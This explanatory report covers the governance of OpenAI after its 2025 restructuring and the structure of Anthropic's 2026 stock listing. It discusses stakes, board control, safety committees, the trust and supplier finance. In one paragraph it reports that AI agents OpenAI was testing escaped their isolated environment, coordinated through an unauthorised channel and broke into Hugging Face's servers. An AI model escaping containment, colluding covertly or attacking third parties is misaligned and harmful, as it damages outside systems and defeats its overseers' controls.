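OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of it, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27%, worth about $135 billion, and employees and other investors held the rest. Microsoft's share would have been 32.5% without OpenAI's recent fundraising, according to OpenAI (2025).

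These percentages are economic interests. The Foundation's power to appoint the company's directors comes from a separate class of stock, Class N, so it does not shrink when OpenAI sells shares to new investors.

The restructuring also abolished the caps on investors' profits. The Foundation lost its claim to everything above the caps and received ordinary shares instead. Whether it gained or lost depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. According to David Schizer's analysis of the 2023 terms, prepared for Musk's lawsuit, the nonprofit would have received about $6 billion of the first $275 billion that OpenAI paid out, and everything after that. As a rough comparison, with 26% of the shares it would receive 26% of every payout.

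If OpenAI paid out $200 billion over its lifetime, the nonprofit would have received less than $6 billion under the old terms and would receive $52 billion under the new ones. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $731 billion under the old terms, against $260 billion now. The nonprofit would receive the same amount under either arrangement if total payouts were about $363 billion. In practice the break-even point would have been higher, because the cap on Microsoft's largest investment was growing by 20% a year. Ten years of increases would have raised that cap from $60 billion to more than $370 billion, and the break-even point to nearly $800 billion.

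The Foundation therefore gains from the exchange if OpenAI becomes merely a large company and loses if it becomes the most valuable company in history. Critics care most about the second case, because the caps existed to share the wealth from AGI. Transformer reported that Zvi Mowshowitz argued shortly before the settlement that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares. OpenAI replied that the Foundation also held a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the company's value reached a certain milestone, but did not say how many. A later tax filing valued the Foundation's rights to further shares at $26.8 billion, about a fifth as much as the shares it already owned. If those rights are the warrant, they bring the Foundation closer to the stake Mowshowitz considered fair but still leave it far short.

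### Microsoft's new terms

Microsoft had the right to approve changes to OpenAI's structure, so OpenAI needed an agreement with Microsoft as well as with the two states. Under the contract the two companies signed in October 2025, Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and these rights now included any models OpenAI might build after reaching AGI. OpenAI also committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. In exchange, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power and any claim to OpenAI's consumer hardware.

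The contract also changed who could decide that OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI could previously decide this alone, and Microsoft worried that it would do so too early, according to Fortune (2025). Now a panel of independent experts would have to verify the claim, though Transformer noted that it was unclear how the panel would work or what definition it would use. Even a verified declaration would no longer cut Microsoft off from new models. It would end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise expire in 2030. The nonprofit's directors had therefore lost one of their few ways to put pressure on Microsoft.

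The companies changed the terms again on April 27, 2026, as OpenAI (2026) announced.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Where OpenAI may sell | API products on Azure only, except to US national security customers; other products on any cloud | All products on any cloud, though normally on Azure first |
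| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap, whatever OpenAI's technical progress |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |

Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI as part of a cloud deal, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, and the April agreement removed the exclusivity that would have conflicted with OpenAI's use of Amazon's cloud.

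OpenAI evidently still had to agree with Microsoft, its largest investor, on whether it could publish a model's weights. In October 2025, the companies listed changes to their contract, one of which allowed OpenAI to release open-weight models that met "requisite capability criteria". They did not explain the criteria, and OpenAI had released its two gpt-oss models two months earlier, so it is hard to know what the old contract prohibited.

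OpenAI remains very important to Microsoft's business. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11% of the company's total. That was more than Microsoft earned from Xbox, or from search and advertising.

### The attorneys general's conditions

Jennings and Bonta agreed not to oppose the restructuring if OpenAI accepted a list of conditions. Jennings published hers with a statement of no objection. Bonta's office signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a contract with OpenAI. The two sets are nearly the same, but the California contract is more detailed.

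The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors as long as it holds the Class N shares, and only the Foundation's board can decide to give those shares up. The Foundation can also remove directors. Both documents describe the power to appoint as "sole" but do not use that word for the power to remove, so other shareholders may have some part in removals. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, merge, sell material assets or issue more Class N shares.

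#### Safety decisions

On most matters, OpenAI Group's directors balance profit against the public benefit, as in any PBC. But on safety and security issues, the company's charter requires them to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

Suppose OpenAI had finished a model that would earn $5 billion a year, and testers found that it gave real help to people attacking power grids. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the lost revenue against the danger, and Delaware law would protect almost any informed decision. OpenAI Group's directors would have to consider only whether releasing the model served the mission. They could still release it if they believed its benefits to humanity outweighed the danger. A director might also argue that the revenue would serve the mission by paying for research on safer models, and the wording does not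 clearly rule this out.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee is the main check on such reasoning. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can stop a release even when the model falls within OpenAI's risk thresholds. A separate contract must give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. OpenAI has not published that contract or explained how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell which decisions the committee is entitled to review.

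The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He can attend all of the company's board meetings as an observer and receives all the information its directors regularly receive, plus anything further they get about safety. The directors who dismissed Altman did not have this kind of access.

#### Overlapping boards

When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except Kolter was also a director of OpenAI Group. Both states required that, within a year, the Foundation have a second director who is not on the company's board. California also required people who serve on both boards to take annual training reminding them that their duty is to the mission. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide this training.

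A majority of the company's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. But the board itself decides whether a relationship could compromise a director's judgment.

#### Notice and enforcement

The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, or any significant reduction in the rights of the Class N shares. It must give the same notice before the Foundation or the company moves its headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal and charge the Foundation for them. Delaware requires advance notice of significant changes in governance.

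Notice gives the attorney general time to act but no veto. To stop a sale, he would probably have to go to court. Disputes under the contract go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The contract sets no fines or other penalties, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. It binds only the attorney general and OpenAI, so an employee or a member of the public who thought OpenAI had broken it could complain to the attorney general but probably could not sue under it.

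Bonta's promise not to object depends on whether what OpenAI told him was accurate, including that the terms were financially fair to the nonprofit. Senior managers must be available to meet with his office every quarter, and some of the Foundation's directors must be available twice a year. The company must also publish a report on its mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware law requires of a PBC.

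California also had an economic interest in the outcome. The contract credits OpenAI with thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in benefits to the state's economy, and its first condition is that OpenAI keep its headquarters there. An attorney general might hesitate to take a major employer to court over a disputed safety decision. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics considered the deal full of holes. OpenAI did not respond when the news organization CalMatters asked what would keep the Foundation independent.

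### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit could have undone the restructuring. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he asked the court to remove Altman from the board and end OpenAI's for-profit status. He also wanted damages, which The Decoder (2026) put at $134 billion.

Musk's two main claims were that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and had unjustly enriched themselves. A charitable trust exists when someone gives money for a particular charitable purpose and the recipient accepts a duty to use it for that purpose. Musk had given $38 million and said he had intended it for a research lab that would develop AI for humanity's benefit. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. OpenAI's lawyers answered that his donations had come with no conditions and that OpenAI had needed to restructure to compete with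 Google DeepMind. They also argued that he had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire OpenAI's employees for a competing business.

The trial began in Oakland, California, on April 27, 2026, and included about three weeks of testimony. The main evidence for Musk's side was Schizer's analysis of the profit caps, Altman's text messages with Microsoft about new directors, and former colleagues' testimony that Altman had misled them. Musk's proposal to attach OpenAI to Tesla and his 2016 email agreeing that OpenAI should become less open worked against his case.

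On May 18 the nine jurors decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. The time limit was three years, according to Fortune (2026), and Musk had sued in 2024. OpenAI had created its capped-profit company and taken $3 billion from Microsoft by mid-2021, but Microsoft's $10 billion investment came in 2023.

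The jurors therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. They also didn't decide the claim against Microsoft or the argument about Musk's conduct, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The result removed a threat to the restructuring but didn't show that the restructuring was lawful or fair.

Musk called the finding a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. He said letting the decision stand would create a precedent for looting charities. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because Musk's deadline to sue depended on the facts and she thought substantial evidence supported the jury. Appeals courts seldom overturn factual findings with that kind of support.

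### Whether the Foundation controls the company

The Foundation has the formal power to replace the whole board of OpenAI Group, but most of the Foundation's directors sit on both boards and would be dismissing themselves. Transformer described the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Gioino (2026) reports that Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, said Altman had selected the current board. Fried's claim is too simple for the first directors after the 2023 crisis. The old board formally appointed them after negotiating with Altman, and one of them had voted to dismiss him.

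The overlap between the two boards grew in July 2026, when David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, joined both (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both banks are OpenAI customers, and OpenAI features them on its website. Not For Private Gain (2026) argued that this might give the two men a conflict of interest, and that most other directors also had business ties to OpenAI or financial interests in the AI industry.

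The Foundation appointed its second separate director, Paul Christiano, in September 2026, shortly before the deadline. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and later worked on testing AI models for the US government. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. The Foundation described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and said its governance was stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions.

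Christiano's appointment satisfies Delaware's condition, which requires two Foundation directors, including Kolter, without seats on the company's board. California's condition is worded slightly differently, requiring "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides Kolter. Christiano is enough if "current" refers to the deadline, which seems the more natural reading. If it refers to the day of the agreement, a newcomer would not count, and one of the existing directors would have to leave the company's board, which would have done more to separate the boards.

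#### What the committee has done

The best evidence that the Foundation uses its powers comes from Kolter's testimony at Musk's trial. He said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model's release, that its requests for more information had delayed other releases, and that nobody had resisted. This is more than many critics expected of a part-time committee. But the models, dates and reasons are not public, so it is impossible to tell whether the delays harmed OpenAI in any important way.

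In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents had communicated through a channel they were not supposed to have, and about 700 took part in the attack. On June 27 OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop the tests. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were behind the break-in, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

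Not For Private Gain cited these events as a reason to doubt that the company was putting safety first, as its charter requires. They are strong evidence of poor safety decisions by employees, but weaker evidence about the Foundation, because OpenAI has not said whether the committee knew of the earlier warnings. Either the committee knew and allowed the tests to continue, or Kolter was not told something important despite his right to information. OpenAI said that the committee would oversee the investigation.

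The committee may lack the staff to do more. Not For Private Gain found no public sign in September 2026 that the Foundation employed anyone to help it supervise the company, and the Foundation had no chief executive. Asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff who worked on AI safety research, Taylor called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". A supervisor does not need to do its own research, but this is still an odd description from the chair of a board whose committee can overrule the company on safety.

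The campaign also checked 20 of OpenAI's commitments. It confirmed that OpenAI was keeping five and presumed it was keeping another eight because there was no sign of a breach. It listed three as possible violations, including the rule on safety decisions. The remaining four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The campaign's lawyers opposed the restructuring and so were not neutral, but they had trouble judging compliance mostly because they lacked information. OpenAI's first annual report on its mission, which had not appeared when they wrote, could supply some of that information.

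#### Too little control or too much

Fried, by contrast, thinks the Foundation's directors are no more constrained than the board that dismissed Altman in 2023, and that this should concern investors. He told Gioino that the present directors are "probably not going to do anything crazy", but that a structure has to work for decades and their successors may be less friendly to the company.

Fried and Not For Private Gain largely agree that the Foundation has great legal power and that investors cannot easily take it away. The campaign is more worried that directors close to the company will not use this power when safety requires it, while Fried is more worried that other directors will one day use it recklessly and damage both the investors and the mission. Appointing more independent directors would reduce the first danger but might increase the second.

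Gioino reported that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. The OpenAI Foundation now gives its mission as "to ensure artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The removal has attracted a lot of attention, but Fried considered it "not that consequential" because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety. Not For Private Gain listed keeping the mission unchanged among the commitments OpenAI was meeting. The California contract preserves the mission as written in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Jennings described that mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI. The legal duty therefore seems to have survived, and the shorter wording matters more as a sign of what OpenAI chooses to emphasize.

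### The Foundation's money

The nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with about $167 billion, nearly all in OpenAI shares and rights to more of them. This made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It awarded about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organizations in 2025.

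The grants came to about 0.02% of the assets, but the comparison is somewhat unfair. The Foundation received its shares only at the end of October, and it cannot give shares in a private company to a clinic as easily as cash. Its later plans are a better test. At the time of the restructuring it committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", meaning practical ways of limiting the harm that AI might do. In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year, and at $1 billion a year the full commitment would take 25 years to spend.

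Not For Private Gain considered this too slow, particularly because Altman had said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Private foundations must pay out about 5% of their assets each year, but the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, so the rule does not apply to it. If it did, the payout would be roughly $10 billion a year, based on the campaign's valuation of the stake at $200 billion by September. The foundation could fund spending by selling ordinary shares and still keep control, because its Class N stock lets it appoint the board.

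The campaign approved of the Foundation's choice of causes and some of its appointments, including OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba to lead the resilience program and Jacob Trefethen, an experienced science funder, to lead the life sciences program. It was more doubtful about the Foundation's support for RAISE US, a project to help American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be funding their contributions with company money, while OpenAI's came from the charity.

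Taylor defends the arrangement by arguing that the business and the charity now support each other. In a blog post that Fortune quoted when the restructuring closed, he wrote that OpenAI's commercial success would raise the value of the nonprofit's shares and so fund its philanthropy. Those shares also give the Foundation a financial reason not to slow the company down. If stopping a release reduced OpenAI's value by 5%, the Foundation would lose more than $8 billion on its holding at the end of 2025, about 200 times what it gave away that year. The rule that directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions is meant to stop them from weighing such losses, but no outsider can check whether it does.

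### OpenAI's plans for a stock market listing

Altman said on the day of the restructuring that OpenAI would probably have to go public to raise the money it needed. By May 2026 investors valued it at $852 billion, according to the Associated Press (2026), and Musk's defeat that month removed one obstacle to a listing. In July, Dina reported that OpenAI was considering a 2027 listing. Anthropic listed first, in November 2026.

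A listing would make it easier for shareholders to enforce the company's duties as a PBC. They now need 2% of the stock to sue, which would cost about $17 billion at the May valuation. After a listing, $2 million worth would be enough. Shareholders who think the company gives up too much profit could sue as easily as those who think it neglects the mission.

New shareholders would still have no say in appointing directors unless the Foundation gave up its Class N rights. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that these rights and the safety committee's contract would survive a listing. If investors would not pay a reasonable price for a company they cannot control, Fried said, it "wouldn't surprise me" if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. OpenAI would need California's written consent to end its contract with the state, so Bonta or his successor would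 have to decide how much of the Foundation's control to give up for the listing.

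## Anthropic, its cloud investors and its stock market listing

A group that had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in January 2021. They needed outside money for computing power as much as OpenAI did. To protect its mission from investors, OpenAI had put a nonprofit above its business. Anthropic's founders instead made the business itself a PBC and gave a separate group of trustees the right to elect some, and eventually most, of its directors. Anthropic announced this arrangement, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman.

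In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. It gave its founders a new controlling vote as part of the listing. It also had to publish the trust's terms and many of its supplier contracts, with large parts blacked out.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why the company did not think being a public benefit corporation (PBC) was enough. Only shareholders can hold a PBC's directors to account, so the directors have little personal reason to put the public first. Unlike customers and suppliers, the general public cannot bargain with a company over how it is treated, and Anthropic expected AI to affect the public enormously, from better health to "fundamental threats to humanity". It therefore wanted most of its directors to answer to people with no financial stake in the company.

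The trust has the same purpose as the company, and its power comes from a special class of shares, Class T. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who worked on the trust's design as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees would at first elect one of the company's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. Anthropic promised that they would elect a majority of the board within four years. It also created a board seat to represent recent investors directly.

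The trustees also receive advance notice of actions that could significantly change the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an October analysis of the charter, gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. To stop such an action, the trustees would have to act through the directors they elect, because the right to notice does not let them forbid it.

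Anthropic did not expect the trustees to get involved in ordinary business. It thought they could, for example, make sure that the company's leaders tested future models for catastrophic risks and secured them against foreign governments, rather than making it their top priority to be first to market.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors to one-year terms, and they must consult the company's directors and chief executive about these appointments. They may ask Anthropic for any information they reasonably need, but the company can withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' confidential data. The trustees are therefore independent of investors but fairly close to management.

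Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health executive, is the only one of the original five trustees still serving. Lichtenberg lists the others as of October 2026 as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, with the fifth seat empty. The original group included Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026, and none of the present trustees has a comparable background in AI safety. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

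#### Four seats, but not always a majority

Anthropic's board now has seven seats, and Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026. But one of the trust's directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and loops found in early October that the trustees had not replaced him. That left three directors from the trust and three others: the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are Anthropic's chief executive and president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The charter at that time let the chief executive break ties, so for more than four months the trust's directors could not have outvoted the rest of the board if Dario Amodei had sided against them.

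The final prospectus, the version of the filing that investors received when they bought shares, complicates this further. Zinner's diagram of the board shows that one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval, but it does not show who gives it. If it is anyone outside the trust, the trustees can fill only three of the seven seats by themselves.

### The clause that lets others overrule the trust

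Anthropic called the trust an experiment and did not want to be stuck with a bad design. It expected to make most changes by agreement between the trustees and either the board or the shareholders. It also included "failsafe" provisions, which let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues describe this as a safeguard for shareholders against the trustees. The required supermajority would grow over time, because Anthropic would know more about how the trust worked and its technology would be more powerful.

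Critics saw the same clause as a way for investors to remove the mission's main protection. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. This criticism was hard to answer because Anthropic kept the details private. Its 2023 announcement did not state how large the supermajority had to be or which shares counted toward it.

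Some of the figures later became public through the company's charter. According to Longterm Wiki (2026), a reference site that uses an AI model to check its entries against sources, the threshold before November 2025 was 75% of the voting power. The count excluded non-voting preferred stock, so large investors without votes could not have used it. In November 2025, according to the site, the threshold rose to 85%. Holders of slightly more than 15% of the votes could then block a change, where they had previously needed more than 25%. In both periods, an alternative route depended partly on the founders' shares.

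Anthropic amended its charter in September 2026, and by October loops could find nothing in the new version that let shareholders override the trust. To convert the trust's stock into ordinary shares, Anthropic would have needed the trust's consent and several supermajorities. Loops supposed that the override must now be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Two weeks later, Theo Francis of the Wall Street Journal also complained about secrecy, in an article that Bilanz published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). Anthropic was already courting stock market investors, who still could not read the rules of the trust that would choose most of its board.

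Anthropic published the trust agreement with its stock market filing on October 26. Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading of the filing that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. An override therefore seems to still exist after the listing, but outside investors have lost most of their say in it. The founders now have 50.1% of the general vote, so no supermajority of those votes is possible without them.

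Fortune (2026) reported in June that legal scholars preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors could end the trust's role, which they thought made a mission-focused board workable. If founders and employees control that override, it would reassure investors much less.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's filing divides the company's stock into five classes, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote.

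| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, with one vote per share and 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A limited set of protected matters | No |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | General matters, always with 50.1% of the vote | No |
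| N | Mainly suppliers and cloud companies, plus Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |

The general vote elects the three directors the trust does not choose and decides most other shareholder questions. The founders cannot use their 50.1% to elect the trust's directors, and the trustees have no say in the general vote. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the founders' power and the trust's should therefore not be added together as percentages of the same vote.

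Class E shares, the least familiar part of the design, go to employees in addition to any ordinary stock they own. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that employees lose their Class E shares if they go to work for a competitor. Employees would presumably use these shares to take part in overruling the trust.

Seven people decide how to vote the founders' share: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mann has no part in these decisions, although he has worked at Anthropic since it began and the company still considers him a co-founder. The seven may also name successors, in order of preference, and keep the names confidential, so shareholders may not know who would take a founder's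 place.

Class F disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain at Anthropic. Directors would then serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year, according to Reuters in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Companies once used such staggered boards to slow hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have given them up because they make directors less responsive to shareholders. The trust would still elect the majority of directors, and Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic at that point. If Class T also disappeared, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

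#### What the founders keep if they give away their shares

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stock in the company. Lichtenberg's figures allow an estimate of how this would affect their wealth and their votes.

Before the listing, the seven founders each had about 240 million Class A shares, or 1.68 billion in total. Anthropic had also put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund, which implies a total of about 17 billion shares. The founders therefore owned roughly 10%. Anthropic issued another 1.4 billion shares in November, which reduced their stake to about 9%, worth $139 billion at the offer price of $83. If all seven carried out their pledges, they would have 336 million shares left, a little under 2% of the company, worth about $28 billion.

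| | Founders' economic interest | Class F's part of the general vote |
|---|---|---|
| After the listing | About 9% | 50.1% |
| After giving away 80% | Just under 2% | 50.1% |

Suppose the founders have given away shares and every public investor then votes against the founders' candidates for the three general seats. The founders' single share would still carry 50.1% of the vote, against 49.9% for all the Class A shares together, so their candidates would win. Their remaining Class A shares would only widen the margin slightly. The founders could also defeat a shareholder proposal to publish more safety data or to pay a dividend. In the filing, Anthropic warns buyers of Class A stock that they generally cannot affect any result, "regardless of how they vote".

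Public investors can decide a general vote when a majority of the founders cannot agree, because the founders' votes are then split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. If 70% of the Class A votes went against a proposal, 70% of the founders' votes would too, and it would fail.

In a deadlock, it would matter who votes the Class A shares that the founders have given away. Rijo found that Dario Amodei holds irrevocable proxies to vote the Anthropic shares owned by two charities. These proxies add little while the founders agree, but they would matter more if the founders were divided or if Class F ended.

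### What Amazon and Google hold

Amazon and Google each own more of Anthropic than the seven founders together. Zinner reports that after the offering Amazon had 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, not counting a small dilution from extra shares. At the $1.5 trillion valuation Reuters expected, these stakes would be worth about $220 billion and $200 billion. Both companies hold only non-voting Class N stock.

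The cloud investors' shares would gain votes if sold. Anthropic states in its filing that Class N shares generally become Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. This makes the stock easier to sell, because the buyer receives ordinary shares. Buyers could not use these shares to take over the company, because all Class A shares together are limited to 49.9% of the vote while the founders' share exists.

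Amazon's contract also limits how much of Anthropic it can own. Rijo gives the limit as 12%, which seems to conflict with the 14.6% in the final prospectus. Part of Amazon's stake came from notes, a form of debt, that converted into shares when Anthropic went public. The limit may apply only to some of Amazon's holdings or only to certain purchases, but neither Rijo nor Zinner explains the difference.

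Google and Amazon both released some of their money in stages. Google could make $30 billion of its funding depend on whether Anthropic reached revenue targets, while Amazon's staged funding depended on computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out the targets and the units of capacity in the published contracts, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the conditions are.

Anthropic's cloud investors also supply its computing capacity. In May 2026, Anthropic announced that it had agreed to take up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon, which remained its main cloud provider, and five gigawatts from Google and Broadcom. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure in the October filing. Zinner puts the company's total commitments at about $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

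#### Suppliers in the stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that investors had bought 1.127 billion Class A shares for $93.5 billion. At the same time, seven technology companies bought $26 billion of Class N stock in a private sale: Google, Broadcom, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Micron and the investment arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Zinner notes that five of the seven already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners.

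Some of this money had already been promised. Google paid about $10 billion out of the $20 billion that Anthropic could still draw under certain conditions. AMD had promised to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed its chips, and it paid half of that immediately. Anthropic thus gave up $12.5 billion of future financing for the same amount in cash, and benefited because it no longer had to meet conditions to get the money.

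### Broadcom's notes

Broadcom supplies computing equipment to Anthropic, extends it credit to pay for that equipment and has owned about $1 billion of its stock since November. An Anthropic subsidiary leases the equipment and owes Broadcom a quarterly fee. Under an agreement that took effect on March 31, 2026, Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of these fees with notes, which are promises to pay later. Broadcom lends by accepting these notes and does not advance any cash.

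The notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Anthropic adds the interest to the amount owed each quarter instead of paying it as it falls due, so the interest compounds.

If Anthropic used a note to pay $1 billion of rent and left it outstanding for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion at 9% interest, or about $1.9 billion at 13%. These terms let Anthropic install chips well before the chips have earned back their cost. But if Anthropic breached its agreement, the interest rate on its new borrowing would rise by almost half, probably when it was already short of money.

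### Whether suppliers without votes have leverage

Zinner observes that these contracts give suppliers rights that their shares do not, but that this doesn't show anyone has used those rights to pressure Anthropic. There is no public evidence that Amazon, Google or Broadcom has threatened to withhold money or chips to change a decision about a model. Still, the terms could influence Anthropic's directors without any threat.

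In a hypothetical case, a majority of Anthropic's board wants to postpone a finished model's release by six months because of a safety problem, but the delay would make the company miss a revenue target on which $10 billion of funding depends. The charter would allow the directors to wait, but they would know that waiting would cost the company $10 billion on top of the lost sales. The contract would make the delay more expensive even if Google never objected or knew about the disagreement.

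This kind of funding is also least dependable when a developer most needs it. If customers moved to a competitor, Anthropic's revenue would fall, and it could also lose funding it had planned to use for its computing bills. It would then have to ask its suppliers for better terms or sell more stock at a lower price.

Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion of the money it raised in its listing. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fell due in the twelve months after September 2026, so the money would cover more than a year and a half of commitments at that rate, even without any revenue. But this was only about 13% of its total commitments, and the rest would have to come from sales or new financing.

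Anthropic also has several suppliers, since Claude is available on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic uses chips from more than one company. This makes it harder for any one supplier to dictate terms, though Anthropic could not quickly replace five gigawatts of capacity. Amazon and Google also have reason to be careful because they own shares in Anthropic. If a dispute reduced Anthropic's value by a tenth, Amazon would lose about $22 billion on its shares. Google would lose nearly as much, but it might gain customers for Gemini.

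Competition authorities have examined the cloud companies' stakes in AI developers, partly because of such mixed incentives. In Anthropic's case, a supplier's share of the votes is a poor measure of its influence. Amazon, Google and Broadcom can't choose a director, but a board that planned to slow Anthropic's growth would have to take all three into account.

### The mission in the filing

When Anthropic filed to go public, it kept its stated purpose from 2023 word for word. It also kept nearly the same description of the trustees' expertise, which still begins with AI safety although the membership has changed.

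In 2023 Anthropic used extreme risks to explain why it needed an unusual structure. The filing also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Lichtenberg noted, but Mowshowitz found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats the problem of making AI systems do what people intend as mostly routine. In Mowshowitz's view, Anthropic wanted to "sound as much as possible like a normal company" and understated both the danger and its own willingness to give up money for safety.

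Lawyers write much of a stock market filing to protect the company from lawsuits, so its business plans are a better guide to what the company believes. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic mainly plans to use AI to develop better AI, and it expects to lose to its competitors if this fails. That is in tension with the 2023 statement, in which Anthropic presented the trust as a way to keep its leaders from valuing speed above everything else. The two are compatible if Anthropic believes that only a leading company can influence how others behave, as it has argued since before the listing, but this argument gives it a reason to keep racing in almost any circumstances.

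Anthropic was also cautious about slowing down alone. In July 2026 people at AI companies, including Ben Mann, sent the US government a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would take the other steps only if the whole industry did. This could reassure investors, but it might disappoint someone who had read the 2023 announcement as a promise to accept commercial losses for safety.

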